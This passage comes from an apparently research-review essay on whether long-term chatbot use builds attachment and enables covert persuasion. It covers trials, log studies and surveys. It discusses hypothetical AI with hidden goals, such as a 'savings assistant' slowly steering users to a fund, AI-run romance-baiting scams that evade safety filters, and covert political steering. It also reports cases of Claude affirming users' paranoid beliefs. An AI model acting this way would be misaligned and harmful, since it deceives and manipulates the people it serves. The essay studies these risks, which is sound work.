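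People who used the expressive voice, the closest equivalent to a warm version of Llama, ended the month slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. This result doesn't support the idea that warmth creates attachment. All the differences between conditions were small.

Two features of Fang and colleagues' analysis may have hidden an effect. First, they adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot, although the voice affected that time. People talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and longer use was associated with more dependence. If the voice created dependence by keeping people talking, the adjustment would have removed that part of its effect. Second, they took their baseline measure of dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any attachment that formed in that week. In Kirk and colleagues'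 trial, participants already saw the warm versions as more like a friend at the end of the first week, and that difference then stayed about the same.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the trial did not assign them to use it more, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample. The trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could be responsible.

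Shi and colleagues later analysed another outcome from this trial. Their result comes from the same 981 people, so it doesn't count as a second trial. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. The share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

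The share of people choosing an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those with personal topics and by 9.5 among those with open-ended topics, but fell by 1.2 among those with impersonal topics. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that a month of emotional conversations raised interest in AI companionship by 7.5 points. Two separate trials, using different models, suggest that talking to an AI about personal matters makes people more inclined to do so again.

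The size of the shift in Shi and colleagues' analysis warrants caution because 31.6% of the personal-topic group would have chosen an AI before the trial began, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal-topic group. Random assignment would rarely produce such a gap between groups of about 330 people, but attrition might. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 1,911 completed the first survey, and only 981 remained after the researchers excluded those who skipped tasks, hardly used the chatbot or missed surveys. People who disliked confiding in an AI may have been more likely to quit when they had to do it daily, which would have left a personal-topic group unusually open to the idea. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but those who stayed in each group may have differed in other ways too.

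In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to join a control group that played word games such as Wordle. Both groups were asked to do their activity for 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships with family and friends. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

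Four weeks after the trial ended, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the Wordle players. The low Replika figure suggests that three weeks with a companion app does not get most people hooked. But Wordle is a successful daily habit, so Replika could still attract some people to continued use even though it retained a smaller share than Wordle. The researchers had also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept them from getting close to it.

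Guingrich and Graziano's null results are less precise than those of Kirk and colleagues' larger trial. Kirk and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for emotional health extended only 0.05 SD either side of the estimate, which rules out all but a very small average effect of warmth. With Guingrich and Graziano's groups of 78 and 77 people, the interval extends about 0.3 SD either side, before any adjustment for baseline scores, so they could easily have missed a modest effect on loneliness.

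People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had a bigger effect on their social lives. Some participants attributed mental states to the word games too, and those who did so more strongly reported bigger social effects from the games. Part of the link may therefore come from how people fill in questionnaires, rather than from an AI having more influence over people who treat it as a person.

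Guingrich and Graziano also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. In a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people had seven short conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, and liked it less as time went on. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), people who used current chatbots for social and emotional conversations became more attached to them but not more dependent on them.

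### Attachment without a hidden goal

None of the AIs in these attachment trials had a hidden goal. They were friendly or unfriendly for a few weeks, but did not then ask participants to move money or do a favour. The trials therefore test whether repeated contact creates a bond but not whether a manipulator could exploit it.

Attachment might not help a manipulator much. Participants were sorrier to lose the warm versions of Llama than the cold ones but found them no more helpful, and a person can be fond of a companion and still ignore its investment advice. Kirk and colleagues' closest measure of influence was reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI and having used its information or advice, and the warm versions raised it by only 2.7 points. But participants in every group felt fairly comfortable telling the AI personal things, with an average of 68 out of 100.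 A manipulator could use what they revealed even if they felt no affection for the AI.

Kirk and colleagues also collected data on persuasion. In the political sessions, the AI argued for a policy, and participants rated their support for it before and after. Those ratings could show whether the warm versions were more persuasive and whether any advantage grew over the month, but the main paper doesn't report them. Even if it did, they would only measure the effect of open argument. Participants picked their topics from a list of 25, so many may never have heard the same case twice.

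The trials also don't show how attached people would become to an AI that adapted its behaviour to gain their trust. Such an AI could start out reserved, adjust to each person's responses and avoid the excessive warmth that put people off at λ = 1, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' trial λ stayed the same for each participant all month. Llama-3.1-70B was also much smaller than the leading models of its time. But attachment to a real product could be weaker, because these participants were paid to turn up every day and some would otherwise have stopped using the AI in the first week.

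Another trial did measure compliance after a week of trust-building.

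## Can repeated contact gradually change what people believe or do?

The trial that measured compliance grew out of research on fraud. In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend or court someone by text message for weeks or months, then steer them into fake investments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, examined whether an AI could do the befriending.

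Researchers interviewed five scam victims and 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of whom had been forced into the job by traffickers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and gaining their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money, and victims often lost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Scam groups put most of their labour into the stages before a victim hands over a large sum. Weeks of friendly contact may make people more compliant, but they also sort people, since anyone still replying after a month may have been unusually trusting from the start. According to Gressel and colleagues, scammers do most of this sorting early because building trust takes so much work. The scammers therefore presumably think the later weeks are worth the effort.

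### A week of messages and one request

In the trial, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners for seven days. They believed both were human, but one was an AI. At the end, each partner made a harmless request. About 46% of participants did what the AI asked, compared with 18% for the human. Participants also gave the AI higher scores for emotional trust. If people trusted both partners equally, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 0.7% of the time (p = 0.007).

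With 22 participants, 46% is about ten people and 18% is about four. Everyone dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people are in both groups. Participants who helped both partners, or neither, don't show which was more persuasive.

If all four people who helped the human also helped the AI, then six helped only the AI and none helped only the human. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of those six would have been just as likely to help only the human, and the probability of all six helping the same partner would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If the groups don't overlap, ten people helped only the AI and four helped only the human, and the probability of a split at least that uneven is about 0.18. The difference meets the usual standard of 0.05 only if the overlap is complete, because an overlap of three people gives 0.07.

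The AI and the human also made different requests, and the AI's may have been easier to agree to. Nobody received a request on the first day, so we can't tell whether the week of contact made a difference. Even if the AI was more persuasive than the human, it might have done equally well after an hour.

Gressel and colleagues also tested popular safety filters on romance-baiting conversations, and the filters flagged none of them, probably because a friendly message looks harmless by itself. Most of the savings assistant's messages would also look harmless by themselves.

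### Eight weeks of covert argument

A much larger trial tested gradual steering of political views and found very little effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment in which people used a chatbot in their daily lives. Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups.

One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The control group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation openly aimed at changing their minds.

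Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. Kalla estimates that these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

People changed their minds about this policy in the open conversation, and the survey registered the change. That makes the small covert effect much more informative, because it rules out the objections that nobody changes their mind about this policy or that the survey was too crude to detect it.

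If the groups were equal in size and everyone finished, each had about 1,053 people. The standard error of the difference between two groups is then roughly √(1/1,053 + 1/1,053), or 0.044 SD, and the 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from about −0.05 to 0.12 SD. Adjusting for people's initial views would narrow the interval, and attrition would widen it. On these assumptions, the data are compatible with no effect or with one up to about a third as large as that of the open conversation.

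The open and covert persuasion differed in more than secrecy. Everyone in the open-conversation group had to discuss the policy, whereas the covert chatbot could raise it only when a conversation offered an opportunity. The open conversation also came at the end. If the final survey followed soon afterwards, the effect of that conversation had little time to fade, whereas the effect of a covert argument from the second week had about six weeks.

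Timing probably explains only part of the gap. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of one open conversation about immigration immediately and again five weeks later. The effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale, so 57% remained. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues followed up GPT-4o conversations and found that about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At those rates, an initial shift of 0.36 SD would be about 0.14 to 0.2 SD a month or so later, four to six times the covert effect.

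### How often did the topic come up?

Perhaps the covert chatbot had little effect because it rarely had a chance to argue. People asking for recipes or help with an email seldom bring up economic policy, and those who never did got, in effect, the same chatbot as the control group.

Kalla's 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the covert group, whether or not the policy came up. If it came up for a share *p* of them, and the others were unaffected, then

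average effect = *p* × effect on the people for whom the policy came up.

Dividing the average by *p* gives the effect on those people. The table shows the result for several hypothetical shares, using both Kalla's estimate and the upper end of the rough interval.

| Share for whom the policy came up | Effect on those people | Same, using the upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 SD | 0.12 SD |
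| 50% | 0.07 SD | 0.24 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD | 0.48 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD | 1.2 SD |

The main result could mean that covert argument hardly works, if the policy came up for everyone. But if it came up for one person in ten, the same result would mean that covert argument moved those people about as much as the open conversation moved its participants.

The number of mentions per person matters too. In the savings example, each evening's hint might move someone by half a point on a 100-point scale, which is 0.025 SD if the SD is 20. If such hints added up without fading, one or two per person would produce the whole effect Kalla found, so eight weeks of contact may have contained very little persuasion.

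Usage logs could settle this. Both chatbots presumably waited for users to bring up the policy, so the users who did so should be similar in the covert and control groups, at least until the policy first came up. Comparing them would give the effect of covert argument on people who were exposed to it. Researchers could also check whether the difference between the groups was larger among users who returned to the subject several times, although the covert replies, starting with the first, might affect who returned to it.

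If lack of exposure explains the result, a model that can raise the topic itself could have a much larger effect. The savings assistant mentions inflation when its user talks about grocery prices, rather than waiting for a question about investment funds. Personal finance also gives an assistant more natural openings than national economic policy does, because people have bills to pay every month. But an assistant that keeps returning to the same subject is easier to notice.

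### Were the covert arguments too weak?

A chatbot that has to hide its aim may also argue less well, because making many claims could reveal that aim. When Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models argue openly, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Someone who asked for help with a payslip would probably wonder why the chatbot was making that many claims about the minimum wage.

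Experiments on open persuasion suggest that an argument can still work when its aim is hidden or its text is short. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which features of a conversation with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In one version, the researchers removed the instruction to persuade but still let the AI give relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard version. In another version, they asked the AI to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. Only a version without evidence or reasoned counterargument was clearly less effective at reducing belief.

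Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment involved even less text. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 258 words over five turns, yet people became about 13 percentage points more likely to support in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. A covert chatbot could fit that much argument into two or three answers without looking odd if the user had asked about the subject, but it might be limited to a sentence or two if the user had only mentioned it in passing. The strength of covert arguments could therefore depend partly on how the topic came up, as well as how often.

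If the arguments were too weak, trust might not make up for it. After relying on an assistant for a month, people might follow its advice without asking for many reasons. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became more attached to the warm versions of the AI without finding them more helpful. A month of contact would also give an AI plenty of information for tailoring its arguments. Simon reports that in a large experiment on political persuasion, tailoring made little difference, while including more facts made a large difference. But that experiment tailored its messages to people's attitudes and demographics, and a chatbot that someone confides in every evening would have far more information about them.

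### Did people resist?

Participants may have discounted what the chatbot told them because they noticed it kept taking the other side. They may also have had opinions too firm for a few remarks to shift. But people with the same kinds of views moved by 0.36 SD when an AI openly argued with them, which is evidence against the idea that they were generally unwilling to change their minds.

Openness may even have made persuasion harder. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed UK policies with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Some first saw a card that disclosed this aim and showed the chatbot's instructions word for word. The study found that disclosing the aim reduced persuasion. The researchers chose the policies because earlier experiments had produced large shifts on them, so the reduction may not be typical of other subjects.

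*Just the Facts* also tested a warning that the AI would try to persuade participants, and found no detectable effect. The two findings may not conflict. The best estimate was that the warning weakened the AI's persuasive effect by 1.8 points, but the plausible range extended to 6 points, more than half of the usual effect. Verbatim instructions might also put people on their guard more than a general warning does.

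If warnings reduce persuasion, an AI that conceals its aim should have an advantage as long as people don't notice the aim. Secrecy itself is therefore unlikely to have made Kalla's chatbot less persuasive. But someone who catches an assistant pushing an agenda in week three may distrust it for the remaining five weeks, and perhaps lean further toward their original view out of annoyance. The average effect could be close to zero because the chatbot persuaded some people and put off others.

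Some evidence also suggests that people are less inclined to argue with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told to expect a human partner and others an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

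Chen and colleagues found no such difference between a chatbot that presented itself as an AI and one that presented itself as a human. The estimated difference in effect was 0.00 scale points, with a standard error of 0.033. The results may conflict because the topics differed. People have less at stake in the best time to exercise than in immigration policy, and they may defend a political opinion whoever is arguing against it.

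Building trust would matter most if resistance was the main obstacle to persuasion. A friend can disagree with someone about politics without making them defensive, and an assistant might be able to do the same after a month of building goodwill. Trust could also backfire, because people may resent manipulation more when it comes from something they trusted. Kalla's trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because its covert chatbot argued against people's views without being assigned to befriend them first.

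Lack of exposure seems the most likely of the three explanations to account for most of the gap. Short, factual arguments work in other experiments, and Kalla's participants could be persuaded when the conversation was about the policy. This is an inference, though, from a comparison in which several things changed at once. A more informative trial would include a group whose chatbot covertly brought up the policy at a set frequency.

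### What the result implies for politics

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for one kind of threat. A company that quietly slanted its assistant on one policy and waited for users to bring that policy up should expect a much smaller shift than the 21 points a survey experiment would have predicted.

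The conclusion is less secure for other kinds of political influence. A voter who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure has voluntarily started a conversation much like the ones in survey experiments. The covert chatbot also argued about only one policy. A chatbot that slanted its answers on taxes, wages, trade and welfare would have many more chances to influence users, although it might change their views on each issue only slightly.

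Kalla's chatbot was also working against views that people already held. Simon thinks that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing an existing view is harder still. By that reasoning, a manipulator might do better with something people have no opinion on yet, such as an unknown candidate or, for most people who open a savings account, the particular fund that the assistant will recommend in week four.

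Kalla's estimate is too imprecise to show that there was any shift or to rule out a shift of several percentage points. A real shift of even one point across a whole electorate could decide a close referendum. The trial therefore supports the conclusion that covert argument is much weaker than open argument more strongly than the conclusion that covert argument is politically harmless.

### Four weekly debates

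Kalla compared repeated covert argument with a single open conversation. No group had open conversations about the same policy week after week, which would be the simplest way to test whether persuasive effects add up. Talk2AI, the four-week Italian study by Carrillo and colleagues, comes closer because participants discussed the same topic every week. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation.

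The sessions were debates more than attempts at persuasion. Each lasted ten turns, and the first message had to be at least 50 words. Participants saw cards encouraging them to challenge the model by asking for details, offering counterarguments or questioning its certainty. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in their arguments and never let them change the subject. The instructions didn't give it a position to argue for, so researchers had no target view against which to measure changes in what participants believed.

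After each session, participants rated how much their views had changed and how far their original arguments still stood. They also said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity related to the topic. The donation question is more useful than the ratings of change for detecting gradual steering. Someone who would keep €80 after the first week and €60 after the fourth has moved in a definite direction, even though no real money was involved. The researchers also measured trust in language models before every session, so the data could show whether trust rose along with any change in donations.

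Carrillo and colleagues published Talk2AI as a dataset for others to analyse, but it has no control group, which limits what those analyses can establish. If donations to climate charities rose over the four weeks, the conversations might be responsible, but so might a heatwave, news coverage or answering the same question four times. People who discussed climate change can't serve as a control group for people who discussed mathematics, because the two groups were asked about donating to different charities.

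The study randomly assigned participants to one of four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. If people who discussed a topic with one model gradually diverged from people who discussed it with another, the difference between the models would be the likely cause. But this comparison would not detect an effect that was the same for all four models.

Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions, and 770 (29%) remained after quality checks. The dataset includes only people who finished, so any change between the first and fourth weeks occurred in the same individuals. But people willing to argue with a chatbot about climate change for four weeks may enjoy debate more than most, and those who found the model irritating or pushy had reason to leave. If dropout differed between models, it could also bias the comparison between them.

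### Getting people's attention

Kalla's conclusion fits a broader argument that attention is the scarce resource in persuasion. Chen and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing political persuasion into two steps: a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot measure only acceptance.

Chen and colleagues combined their experimental results with estimates of what campaigns pay to reach people. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional campaign methods. The chatbot's advantage was mostly theoretical, because campaigns know how to buy millions of advert views but don't know how to get millions of people to chat with a bot.

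Their experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, which were about as persuasive as campaign videos. More recent models do better at the acceptance step, though this doesn't help a campaign much if voters never start the conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 responses or participants and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

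In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects outside experiments and finds almost none. The most relevant evidence comes from a 2026 US midterm campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand contacted. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale, as people did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on UK policy, the average shift among all the voters contacted would be only about 0.2 points.

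Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts for the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, lost heavily and did worse than the polls had predicted. But the failure of AI-generated adverts reveals little about conversations, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts.

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. But OpenAI can only report the operations it finds, and the most successful ones may also be the best hidden. These operations mostly posted on social media for strangers to read, which is very different from talking with one person every day.

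The attention argument is weaker when someone needs to persuade only a few people. An election campaign has to move a large share of voters, so a reply rate of 1.7% is too low. A fraudster who messaged a million people and got the same reply rate would have 17,000 conversations. If one in a thousand of the people who replied eventually lost $50,000, the scheme would take in $850,000. This fraud example is hypothetical, but it shows why the scammers whom Gressel and colleagues studied can still make money when they contact huge numbers of people and drop nearly all of them.

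The argument also applies differently to an AI product that people already use every day, because neither its developer nor a model with a hidden goal has to buy their attention. Kalla's trial shows that this advantage is smaller than it looks, since someone can use an assistant for eight weeks and hardly ever talk about the subject a manipulator cares about. A persuader who has to wait for an opening depends heavily on which topics people raise themselves. A trial can record those topics only for the people it recruits, while a real product's logs cover everyone who uses it.

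## What can be learned by following users of real products?

Researchers can sometimes follow users of a real product for a year or more, whereas Kalla's eight-week trial is the longest described so far.

Researchers can follow users of real products in four ways. They can survey the same users every few months about their lives and their chatbot use. A company can analyse its own usage logs, which record what people typed or said. Users can donate their chat histories to outside researchers. And when a product changes, because of an update, an outage or an experiment by the company, researchers can compare users before and after the change, or users who got it with users who didn't.

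### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI searched its own logs for signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT and published the results alongside the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports about 36 million automated classifications of more than 3 million conversations, which nobody at OpenAI read. Each classifier used a language model to check for one thing, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user "honey" or whether the user seemed distressed when the chatbot was unavailable. Five broad classifiers checked for themes such as loneliness and dependence. If one of them detected its theme, the system ran some of twenty narrower classifiers.

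The study focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud. Anyone among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice feature on any one day joined a group of "power users" and stayed in it. Their conversations triggered every classifier more often than those of randomly chosen voice users. For some classifiers, including the one for pet names, the rate was more than twice as high. But even among the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most triggered most classifiers rarely or never. Emotional conversations came mainly from the top tenth of these users, and for a few people they made up more than half of their conversations.

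Phang and colleagues looked for changes in individuals over three months. For each person, they calculated the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier, then fitted a straight line to those shares. If the share containing pet names rose steadily from 10% to 40% over 60 days, the line's slope would be half a percentage point a day. Most people's lines were flat or falling, and a small group's rose.

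This is some evidence against a general drift toward more emotional use, but the selection of users weakens it. People entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, when their conversations may also have been unusually emotional, so some decline afterwards was likely. Any attachment formed before that day would not appear in the slope. The analysis also left out everyone with fewer than 14 days of use, about half the group. For people whose emotional use did increase, Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something in their lives caused it.

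Classifier errors add to the uncertainty. The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples. If the broad classifiers missed a conversation, the system skipped the narrower questions and recorded "no" for all of them. Long conversations also produce more false alarms. In the version the researchers used on the trial's transcripts, one flagged message was enough to flag a whole conversation. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of messages would then flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Correcting for this reduced the scores of the heaviest users but left the overall pattern similar.

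For the product logs, the classifiers labeled each conversation as a whole. This avoids that problem, but a longer conversation still contains more text that could trigger a false alarm. If someone's conversations become longer as they get used to ChatGPT, a rise in false alarms could look like growing attachment.

A user survey with 4,076 replies offers a partial check on the classifiers. The researchers could compare answers with classifier results for about 400 power users, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. The classifiers therefore seem to detect something real, even if many labels are wrong.

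### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Anthropic's analysis of its chatbot, Claude, is more relevant to manipulation because it looked for conversations that might distort people's beliefs or decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They had language models rate the potential for three kinds of "disempowerment": Claude giving the user a false picture of reality, the user handing moral judgments to Claude, and the user handing over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to a partner. The possible ratings were none, mild, moderate and severe.

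About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to leave the user with a false picture of reality. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), they had taken an action that didn't reflect their own values, such as sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it.

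Those intervals are narrow because the sample is very large, but they cover only sampling error. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if nobody had been harmed. In validation tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" and "severe" count as a match. However, Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to tell Claude what happened.

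When Claude contributed to a false picture of reality, it usually did so by emphatically agreeing with the user. In some of the severe cases, people described ordinary coincidences as evidence of a plot against them, and Claude confirmed their suspicions. Most groups of conversations with this kind of distortion escalated as they went on. This resembles gradual steering within a session, except that Claude reinforced beliefs that users brought to the conversation.

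The study covers a great many conversations, but privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow anyone from one session to the next. They would probably have missed the savings assistant, whose conversations look harmless one at a time.

### Chat histories that users donate

Outside researchers can get chat histories directly from users instead of from the companies. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations that users of two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, had donated to an earlier study. Of the 303 adults in that study, 167 agreed to share their data, but 37 of them sent only screenshots. After removing pure role-play transcripts, Nguyen and colleagues had 114 transcripts from 110 people.

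Three to five researchers read each transcript and marked 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance. They separately marked 35 kinds of harm, counting a harm only if it was linked to the AI. At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%). Because there were so few transcripts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 54% to 71% for overreliance and 6% to 18% for harm. The intervals don't account for the possibility that people who donate their chats differ from people who don't.

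The 63% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Only 9.8% of users' messages showed any of the 14 behaviours, and five transcripts contained about 61% of those messages. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, as when one user asked it for stories about its life as a spy. The harms were mostly negative emotions and dependency. One user complained that their AI partner no longer sent gifts and poems, and another told the AI that they would hold it responsible if a breakup went badly. Harms and overreliance overlap partly by definition, because dependency counts as a harm and emotional dependence on the AI counts as overreliance.

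Donated histories could show how a relationship develops over months, but few of these did. Only 63 donors' files had usable dates. Their histories spanned 92 days on average, but the median was 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours. At least half of those donors therefore contributed little more than one session.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the overreliance behaviours automatically. At least one setup did well on 12 of the 14 behaviours, but one message in five in the test sets showed the behaviour being tested. In the full transcripts, the researchers found only 16 instances of users claiming an exclusive bond with the AI among 12,726 user messages, so a far larger share of a detector's alarms for that behaviour would be false than in the test sets.

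### Surveys over a year

Surveys can collect information that usage logs mostly lack, such as whether people are seeing their friends or feeling worse than before. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults from the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions.

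People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves and so is harder to change. That is plausible, but the result for isolation comes from a single survey question in an exploratory analysis, and Folk and Dunn urge caution.

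*Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Its main finding is that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. With only two surveys, the researchers couldn't observe the order of events during the year, so some users may have lost touch with friends first and then turned to the app.

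Attrition is also severe, since 63% of the users didn't return. Those who had found a partner and deleted the app might have been especially unlikely to answer, which would make continuing users' lives look worse than average. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results. The correction depends on assumptions about why people left, which can't be fully tested with the data.

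### How a harmless chatbot can look harmful

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Of 1,000 people, 300 are lonely, and 60% of those 300 use the chatbot heavily because they want company. Only 20% of the other 700 use it heavily.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| Everyone else | 120 | 560 | 18% |

If lonely people use a product more and nobody's loneliness changes during the year, heavy use in January will still predict loneliness in December, even though the use didn't cause it. Following people for longer doesn't solve this problem if researchers only compare heavy users with everyone else at the end.

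There is good evidence that people select themselves in this way. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026), a survey of 361 adults, found that lonelier people were more likely to find chatbots easier to interact with than humans, mainly among 18- to 24-year-olds.

An even clearer example comes from Phang and colleagues' early sample of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which most classifiers activated 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. This is probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud. Fang and colleagues' trial assigned people to voice or text at random and found no clear evidence that voice makes people emotional.

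Surveys that question people only once have produced conflicting results on whether chatbot use goes with feeling better or worse. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* covers 20,847 people and reports more depressive symptoms among those who used AI daily. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports less loneliness among older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company. In a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that use didn't directly predict loneliness. The surveys differ in their populations and questions, and people may have had different reasons for using AI.

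### Comparing people with their own past

A better analysis asks whether someone becomes lonelier after using a chatbot more than they used to. Suppose person *i*'s loneliness at survey *t* is

*L*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *bU*ᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

where *a*ᵢ is the person's usual level of loneliness, *U*ᵢₜ is their chatbot use in the months before the survey, *b* is the effect of that use and *e*ᵢₜ is everything else. Subtracting the first survey from the second gives

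*L*ᵢ₂ − *L*ᵢ₁ = *b*(*U*ᵢ₂ − *U*ᵢ₁) + (*e*ᵢ₂ − *e*ᵢ₁)

The usual level, *a*ᵢ, cancels out, along with anything else about the person that stays the same, such as a shy temperament. In the example above, nobody's loneliness changed, so this comparison would correctly show no effect.

Comparing people with their own past can still mislead when something else in their lives changes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people become depressed in the spring. Sixty of them start to use the chatbot more, as do 90 of the other 900. Over the summer, the depressed people gradually stop seeing friends, and their isolation rises by 2 points on a 10-point scale, while nobody else's changes. Average isolation then rises by 60 × 2 ÷ 150, or 0.8 points, among the 150 people who increased their use, and by 40 × 2 ÷ 850, or about 0.1 points, among the other 850. The chatbot caused none of this difference, even though the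 increase in use came before the rise in isolation.

Folk and Dunn partly addressed this problem by asking about major life events such as breakups and moving home. Those events didn't predict more chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the result. A list of events is less likely to capture slower changes such as worsening depression.

The comparison also needs enough data. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, researchers surveyed students three times and tried a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person. The model did not converge, so they used a simpler one that mixes the two. In that model, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness in one interval, but it also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

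Random assignment avoids these problems. In an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, Dunn and colleagues assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or keep a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to a student, and talking to the chatbot reduced it no more than keeping a journal did. This fits Folk and Dunn's suggestion that chatbots may crowd out more rewarding contact with people, but it doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

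### When the product changes

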